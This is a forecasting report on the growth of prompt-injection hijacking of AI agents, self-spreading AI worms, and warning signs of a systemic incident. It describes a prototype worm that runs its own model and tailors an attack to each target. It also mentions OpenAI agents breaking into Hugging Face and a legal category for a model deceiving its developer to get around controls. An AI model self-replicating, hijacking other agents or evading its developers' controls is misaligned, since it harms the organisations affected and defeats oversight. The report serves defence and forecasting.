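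Google's forecasts for 2027, published on 11 November (Google, 2026), have the same weakness. PostToday (2026), a Thai news site, reports that Steve Ledzian, a security executive at Google Cloud, expects attack systems that need only the name of a target, and tools that are harder to detect. Both predictions concern attackers' own AI. If tools do become harder to detect, trackers will also miss a larger share of hijackings.

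### Anthropic's warning about small models

In October 2026 Anthropic found that small AI models can set up inference servers (software that runs a model and answers requests) on different kinds of hardware. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms*, reports the concern that future worms could use this ability to spread across connected devices. A worm that ran its own model on the machines it infected wouldn't need a commercial AI service, so no vendor could stop it by closing an account.

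The research group CleverHans has built a prototype of such a worm. Its language model runs on a single graphics processor and generates a separate attack for each target. Infected machines that are too weak to run the model send their queries to infected machines that can run it. In the group's tests, the worm spread among servers, workstations and smart devices. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, notes that not all experts think such research is cause for panic.

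Anthropic's warning is a forecast about AI-driven malware, not hijacking. As reported, it has no deadline or probability, so nobody can score it. Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with small models people run themselves. A more specific forecast comes from a Manifold question, *AI Warning Signs*, about whether an AI system will copy itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030 without continued human control. Traders put the chance at 82%, but only 18 people had traded.

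Such a worm could still cause many hijackings. It could change the settings or memory of any agent on an infected machine, as the SANDWORM_MODE malware did with AI assistants' settings. It could also write hostile messages for other agents to read, at almost no cost to the attacker. The warning is therefore a reason to raise the estimated chance of a systemic incident, but it should barely change the estimate of how fast ordinary cases will grow.

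Halstead and Righetti (2026) made the most careful forecast of this kind in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters per round. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an "elite exploit" within three months. Such an exploit takes control of widely used software and spreads without any user action.

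In the second world, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high as in the first. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos is much better than earlier models at developing exploits. When they wrote, they judged that the condition had not yet been met because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public.

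Their argument depends on elite exploits being the hardest part of making a worm. A worm that spreads by prompt injection doesn't need such an exploit because it uses hostile text instead. The obstacle for its makers is finding text that works on enough agents and that those agents will pass on.

### Three expectations

People who expect **growth in step with adoption** treat hijacking as a by-product of using agents. In its forecast, Google Cloud attributes the rise in attacks to more powerful models and to more businesses building them into daily work, and Gartner expects incidents to rise as companies connect more agents to tools. Hijackings will grow exactly as fast as the number of agents only if the risk per agent stays constant. If each agent reads 1.5 times as much each year and the hostile share of that material doubles, the success rate of attacks must fall to a third of the previous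 year's level to keep that risk constant.

Others expect **a sudden mass event**. Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, thinks the first big AI hack could be a worm that strikes when nearly everyone has AI reading their email. In this scenario, attackers have spent months or years collecting addresses and other ways to reach AI systems, and are waiting to use them. The scenario also has open models matching GPT-6 or Fable 5 by early 2027.

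This expectation requires that the same text works on many agents at once, and that either each hijacked agent infects more than one other or the attacker can reach them all directly. It also requires an attacker who prefers one conspicuous attack to years of quiet theft. After the early worms, criminals who wanted money mostly chose quiet theft, but a government or a vandal might prefer the conspicuous attack.

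The third expectation is that **defences will improve faster than exposure grows**. Boris Cherny of Anthropic put the success rate of attacks against a fully protected Opus 5 at "~0". Galina Antova, chief executive of the security company Kai, thinks AI could give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 18 months. Alspach (2026), in *Illumio CEO*, reports that Andrew Rubin, who runs another security company, expects the opposite: a "very, very bumpy ride" in 2027 because defences have not kept up. Antova and Rubin are both talking about cyberattacks in general, and both sell defences.

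If the number of agents doubles, the amount each one reads grows by half, and the hostile share of that material doubles, total hijackings will fall only if the success rate of attacks drops by more than a factor of six in a year. The improvement also has to reach people who run old models or host their own agents. An earlier forecast of better defence has had mixed results. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks called 2026 "The Year of the Defender", but Palo Alto Networks' *Cybersecurity in 2026* (2026) reports that sudden changes in the first half left many organisations trying to catch up.

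More than one of these expectations can come true. Defences could reduce ordinary hijackings for several years, and a shared fault could still cause one very large incident.

### Combining the four factors

The expected number of hijackings is the product of four quantities, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. Suppose that in one year the number of agents doubles, each agent reads 1.5 times as much, the hostile share of what they read triples, and the success rate of attacks falls to 0.4 of its old level. Expected hijackings grow by a factor of 3.6 (2 × 1.5 × 3 × 0.4).

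Each of those figures could be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that each true value lies within a factor of 2 of the estimate, in either direction. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, so the product is less uncertain than a factor of 16 (2⁴). If the errors are independent and lognormal (meaning that a value twice the estimate is as likely as one half of it), the combined uncertainty *F* follows from the separate uncertainties *f*:

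**ln F = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + (ln f₄)²]**

If every *f* is 2, *F* is 4, so the 90% range for growth is 0.9 to 14. The next table replaces these round numbers with evidence-based estimates for 2027.

| Factor | Median growth in 2027 | Uncertain by a factor of | 90% range | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 to 3 | 6% |
| Content each agent reads | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 to 3 | 18% |
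| Hostile share of content | 2 | 3 | 0.7 to 6 | 45% |
| Success rate per encounter | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 1.25 | 31% |
| **Hijackings** | **3** | **5.2** | **0.6 to 15** | **100%** |

The estimate for agents is at the top of the 1.5 to 2 range for users because some people run several agents. Nobody publishes how much agents read, so the 1.5 for reading is a guess based on the growth of daily use and longer runs. The range for the hostile share is wide because malicious web text seems to grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, and the share in email could jump within weeks if criminals start adding instructions for agents to bulk phishing.

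The average success rate will probably fall more slowly than the rate for the best models. In the earlier example, a tenth of encounters involved weaker agents and the average success rate was 0.39%. If the robust agents became ten times harder to hijack, the average would fall by only about a fifth, to 0.31%, but if the weaker ones became three times harder to hijack, it would fall by about half, to 0.19%.

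With these estimates, hijackings have about a 14% chance of falling in 2027 and an 11% chance of growing more than tenfold. The risk per agent has about a one in three chance of falling. Average growth is 4.9-fold, well above the median of threefold, because the high outcomes are further from the median than the low ones. An insurer setting prices should use the average.

The errors may not be independent. If attacks work better than expected, criminals will probably write more of them, so the forecast would underestimate both the hostile share and the success rate. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two errors, the range widens to 0.4–20. But a wave of attacks could also prompt vendors to improve defences faster, which would push the correlation down. A correlation of −0.5 narrows the range to 0.8–11.

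The method quickly becomes useless beyond a year. If growth continued at the same rate through 2028 and any error in 2027 was repeated, the median would be a ninefold rise, with a range from 0.3-fold to about 240-fold. This evidence therefore cannot confirm or rule out Gartner's forecasts for 2028.

### Which factor matters most

The hostile share of content accounts for almost half of the uncertainty. If forecasters knew exactly how fast that share would grow, and the growth matched the median, the range for hijackings would narrow from 0.6–15 to 0.9–10. Knowing the growth in the number of agents exactly would barely change the range, even though adoption surveys are by far the most common kind of data. A published yearly count of confirmed injections from one email company would improve the forecast more than ten more adoption surveys.

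The hostile share is also the main obstacle to estimating the number of hijackings, as opposed to their growth. At the starting value of one malicious page in a million, a million agents that each read 1,000 web pages a day would meet about 1,000 malicious instructions a day. At an average success rate of 0.39%, about four of those would succeed each day, or 1,400 a year. If the agents instead each read 100 emails a day and one email in 10,000 were hostile, the same success rate would give about 14,000 hijackings a year. The email rate is invented, and a different guess could easily change the total tenfold.

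Both totals are far higher than the small number of criminal cases on public record. This may be because most hijackings go unnoticed. The starting values may also be too high, since the success rate comes from tests with polished attacks, while most hostile text online is crude.

The gap and changes in reporting both make the forecast hard to score. A fair test would compare confirmed hijackings in 2026 and 2027 at one large provider that used the same detection method in both years.

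### The chance of a systemic incident

The growth forecast leaves out systemic incidents, because a single one could exceed several years of ordinary cases. To make a forecast of these incidents checkable, an incident counts here if one cause hijacks agents at 100 or more unrelated organisations within a week and does real harm. The earlier example assumed five suitable faults a year and a 2% chance that criminals exploit each one on that scale, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one incident a year. That chance falls to about 2% with two faults at 1% each, and rises to about 40% with ten faults at 5% each. Researchers demonstrated two suitable faults in 2026, though others probably went unreported. The chance of exploitation is a judgement, because there are no records to calculate it from.

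The history of earlier malware suggests a somewhat higher figure. The first mass outbreak of worms came six years after the first worm, and the first mass outbreak of email malware came four years after the first example. If the average wait is five years, the chance in any one year is about 18%, but two cases are too few for a reliable average. The lack of a systemic incident so far is also weak evidence, since two years without one would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 78%.

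An estimate of 10% for 2027 is reasonable, with 2% to 40% as a defensible range. TeamPCP's attacks in March and Anthropic's warning about small models are reasons to go higher. The reasons to go lower are that profit-seeking criminals prefer quiet methods and that vendors can update hosted agents quickly.

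## Signs that a systemic incident is near or under way

The clearest sign of a systemic incident would be agents at several unrelated organisations taking the same unusual action within an hour. Slower signs, such as a real attack that passes between organisations through their agents, could give months of warning. Few of these signs have published figures, and the reporting rules that apply in December 2026 do not cover most hijackings.

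### A test for a systemic incident

The estimated 10% chance of a systemic incident in 2027 needs a test that people can apply while events are still unfolding. An event passes if outsiders hijack agents, do real harm, and meet three conditions:

- The hijackings affect at least 100 unrelated organisations. Subsidiaries of one company count once, but customers of the same cloud provider count separately.
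- One cause explains them all, such as the same hostile text, software flaw or compromised supplier.
- They happen within a week, and the number of affected organisations doubles in less time than a typical victim takes to notice and cut off its agent.

Suppose a typical victim takes two days to respond. If the number of affected organisations doubles every six hours, it grows 256-fold (2⁸) in those two days. If it doubles every three days, it grows by only about 60%, and early victims can warn most of the others.

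| Event | 100 unrelated organisations | One cause | Faster than the response | Harmful hijacking of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it infected ordinary computers |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it was an accident |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably | Yes | Yes | No, the altered package installed an agent but did not redirect it |
| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Perhaps, as accounts differ | Yes | Unknown | No, the code was a harmless test |

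Ten confirmed cases with the same cause are a sensible point at which to start treating an attack as systemic, because investigators cannot wait for 100. If the number of affected organisations doubles every six hours, it will grow from ten to 100 in about 20 hours (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings).

### Slow signs

The levels in the last column are judgements, because there are no past systemic incidents to calibrate them against.

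| Sign | Data source | Latest value | Level that should raise the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended runs by agents with standing access | Vendors' logs, surveys about stored logins | Automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of Claude Code sessions; standing access unknown | The share of agents with both doubles in a year |
| Real attacks that pass between organisations through agents | Incident reports | None confirmed | One confirmed case |
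| Injections that ask agents to copy them onward | Web scans, email filters | No public count | The same text from ten unrelated senders or sites |
| Time from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation | Security advisories, incident records | Unknown for agents; 23 days for Code Red | A median under a week for flaws that customers must fix themselves |
| Price of a working attack | Bounties, criminal forums | No price for a fixed task; injection tools from $150 a month | A tenfold fall in a year for the same task |

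The most informative sign would be a confirmed attack that spread from one organisation to another. Only two of the 21 recent promptware cases copied themselves towards new victims, and both were demonstrations. A criminal case would show that such an attack works against agents with ordinary settings and contacts, which laboratory tests have to assume.

Time to exploitation matters relative to time to repair. If companies take 62 days to fix a flaw and criminals take 90 days to exploit it, most customers are safe. If criminals need only a week, customers are exposed for about 55 days.

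Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should move the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a year is a 10% chance of a systemic incident, or odds of 1 to 9, and a sign would appear in 60% of years that have an incident and 20% of years that don't. Seeing the sign triples the odds (60% ÷ 20%) to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If the sign does not appear, the odds halve (40% ÷ 80%), and the chance falls to about 5%. But the absence of a sign is informative only if somebody is looking for it. Nobody publishes a count of self-copying injections, so a lack of reports should barely lower the forecast.

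Signs can also overlap. If attacks become cheaper and exploitation becomes faster because new models are better at hacking, the two changes are partly the same evidence. Tripling the odds once for each change would give a 50% chance, which is too high.

### Fast signs

Nobody publishes a normal level for the fast signs either. Each also has innocent explanations, which an investigator should check first.

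| Sign | Who has the data | Innocent explanation | Level that should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical odd actions by agents at unrelated firms | Model providers, companies that monitor agents | A software update changed how agents behave | Five firms within an hour |
| Sudden use of stored credentials | Login services, cloud providers | A scheduled job or a move to a new system | Long-unused credentials active at ten firms within a day |
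| A provider switches off a connector | Status pages, customers | An ordinary bug | No notice or explanation, and a second provider follows within a day |

The number of firms needed to trigger an alarm depends on how often odd actions happen by chance. Suppose a provider watches 1,000 firms for 100 kinds of odd action, and each kind has a one in 10,000 chance of happening at a given firm in a given hour. If the alarm went off when three firms showed the same kind of odd action in the same hour, the provider would get two or three false alarms a week. If it required five firms, the provider would get about one false alarm every 15 years.

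That calculation assumes the firms' agents behave independently, but agents on the same model often don't. An update could make hundreds of them start using an unfamiliar tool in the same hour. The provider should therefore check each alarm against its record of recent updates and look for behavior an update wouldn't explain, such as agents at different firms sending files to the same new address.

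A company can get a clearer signal by storing a fake credential that no employee or program has a reason to use. One attempt to log in with it shows that someone has found it, and attempts at several unrelated firms on the same day would suggest a common cause.

A connector that goes offline is harder to interpret because the provider may have switched it off to stop an attack, or may have acted on a researcher's report before any attack began. Forecasters should raise their estimates when a provider cuts off a popular connector without warning, then lower them if it publishes a convincing explanation.

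### Estimating R from clusters of cases

Investigators can estimate the reproduction number, R, by tracing where each hijacking came from. Suppose they find 40 compromised agents and trace them to 32 separate origins, meaning agents that an attacker hijacked directly. The average cluster has 1.25 cases (40 ÷ 32), and the cluster formula gives

**R = 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2**

Counting the links between cases gives the same answer. Eight of the 40 agents caught the attack from another agent, so each case led to an average of 0.2 others. With so few cases, the 95% range from chance alone is about 0.09 to 0.39, assuming the number of agents each case hijacks follows a Poisson distribution.

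Missed links make the estimate of R too low, because an agent that caught the attack from another agent is counted as a new origin. If investigators found only half the links, 16 of the 40 cases were really secondary and R was 0.4. If they found only a quarter, R was 0.8. Links between companies matter most for a systemic incident, and they are probably the easiest to miss, since tracing one requires logs from both companies.

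Investigators can also overestimate R. An attacker who sends the same email to ten firms creates ten separate origins, but an investigator who sees identical text might assume that one firm infected the rest. Investigators can use timing and message records to tell the two situations apart. Large clusters also attract more attention than single cases, so R will look too high if investigators miss many single cases.

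A more serious limitation in an emergency is that the formula can never give an R above 1. If one origin leads to 1,000 cases, the result is 0.999, whether the attack is about to die out or growing rapidly. During an outbreak, investigators should instead count cases by generation. If 10 origins lead to 15 cases and those lead to 22 more, R is about 1.5.

For well-protected commercial agents, the starting range for R was 0.01 to 0.3. An estimate above 0.5 from a few dozen well-traced cases should change a forecaster's mind, because each direct hijacking would then lead, on average, to at least one more.

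### The outages of November 2026

A cluster of technology failures in November 2026 shows how easily people can see a common cause where there may be none. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | A "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
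| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights stopped nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments were delayed | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights were delayed | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services failed | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue |
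| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went offline | Maintenance |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft specifically ruled out "AI / agents". Its statement is stronger evidence than Marriott's, because Microsoft identified a particular defect that investigators could check, while Marriott's "technical issue" explains almost nothing. Seven organisations with several different stated causes do not come close to passing the test. Only the Microsoft outage affected many unrelated organisations at once, and it involved no hijacked agents.

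Chance can produce such a cluster more often than people expect. If two outages of this size happened in an average week, about one year in five would include a week with at least seven. News coverage adds to the effect, because after the first few failures journalists report others they might have ignored in a quieter week.

Some of the failures may still share an indirect cause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. Urgent patching can therefore cause failures at unrelated organisations at the same time without any attacker, and a monitor that looked only for simultaneous failures would raise a false alarm.

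Real attacks also continue during a false alarm. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that a cyberattack breached an unclassified CIA system, and that nobody had established who was responsible. Anyone who already believed the outages were an attack could easily have taken the breach as confirmation.

False alarms can also do harm. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic buying. Because systemic incidents are rare, even a good warning system would produce mostly false alarms. If the yearly chance of an incident is 10%, and a system detects 90% of incidents but raises one false alarm a year, only about 8% of its alarms are real (0.09 ÷ 1.09). The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as blocking a connector's outgoing messages for an hour while engineers compare logs.

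### Who could see the signs

Model providers have the widest view because they process requests from thousands of organisations, and they could notice the same hostile text arriving at many of them. But each provider sees only its own customers, and often can't see what an agent's action led to. Suppose an attack has reached 12 organisations, of which five use Anthropic's models, four use OpenAI's and three use Google's. No provider alone would see enough cases to reach the threshold of ten that should prompt a response, though together they would see all 12.

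Providers could compare suspicious texts without sharing customers' messages by exchanging fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the texts. But an exact fingerprint changes if even one word does, and the worm that Zhang and colleagues tested on OpenClaw agents grew vaguer as models reworded it. So providers would also need to compare what the agents did, such as which outside address they contacted.

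Decoy agents could fill some of the gaps. A decoy has a mailbox, invented files and fake credentials but no user, so nearly any instruction it receives from outside is spam or an attack. Its operator can record what it would have done and block any message that could harm others. The honeypots that Symantec and the SANS Internet Storm Center used imitated model services. A decoy agent would also show which injections succeed and which contain instructions to copy them.

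If one in 1,000 of the agents an attacker might reach were a decoy, an attack on 10,000 random agents would reach about ten decoys, and the chance of missing them all would be about one in 22,000. An attack on 100 random agents would have about a 10% chance of reaching a decoy. Decoys would also miss attacks that spread through existing contacts, unless real people and companies corresponded with the decoys.

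Worms were easier to watch than hijacked agents because worms tried addresses at random, including unused ones that researchers could monitor. A machine infected with Code Red tried 11 addresses a second, so it would take about 23 seconds on average to reach a monitor that covered one address in 256. Hostile emails go to chosen recipients, so monitoring unused addresses would not give researchers the same view of attacks on agents.

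The institutions of that period are a better model than the method. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US government funded after the Morris worm of 1988, collected reports and coordinated responses. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues called for a "cyber" version of the Centers for Disease Control. A similar body for agents could receive fingerprints from competing providers, run decoys and publish estimates of R. Providers would need to agree to cooperate before an emergency, because negotiating access to logs could take longer than the attack.

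### What companies have to report

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in late 2026 | Would a customer's hijacked agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The Act is binding; the code is voluntary | Possibly, if the breach is serious and the provider learns of it |
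| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force | Almost never |
| CIRCIA, a US federal law | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | Final rule under White House review in November | Probably, if the incident is substantial |
| US rules on sensitive government data | Federal contractors | 72 hours | Not final in October | Probably, if the agent exposes protected data |

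The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can follow to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they become aware of their model's involvement. The breach counts even if the model led to it only indirectly, so the hijacking of a customer's agent could qualify. But one leaked tax document probably isn't serious enough, and the provider may never hear about a larger theft.

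The *Code of Practice for GPAI* calls for providers to make it easier for customers and others to report incidents to them. It also calls for providers to include patterns of near misses, but only in their reports on serious incidents. Regulators might therefore never hear about a shared fault that researchers found before criminals did, although such faults are some of the best evidence about the chance of a systemic incident.

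The threshold in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much higher. A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a model, causing death or injury
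- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. An attack that hijacked agents at 1,000 companies and cost each one $500,000 would total $500 million, half the financial threshold. The duty to report applies to the developer, not to the customer whose agent was hijacked. The customer could report the case voluntarily, but the law exempts critical incident reports from public records requests.

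When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules in September (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The threshold matters beyond California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

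The US federal rules would apply to the victims of attacks, not the developers. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes its deadlines. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October with its scope still undecided, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Separate rules for contractors were also nearly complete that month, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026).

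CISA has expanded its incident form to collect details based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Anthropic found no category in that catalogue for an AI system directing an attack. The reports would therefore be far more useful for counting hijackings if the form also asked whether an AI agent took any of the reported actions.

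Mandatory reports will help more with signs that develop slowly than with fast ones. An attack that doubles in size every six hours doubles 12 times in 72 hours and 20 times in five days. By then it would have reached nearly every agent it could, so an early warning has to come from providers and decoys that share data within the hour.
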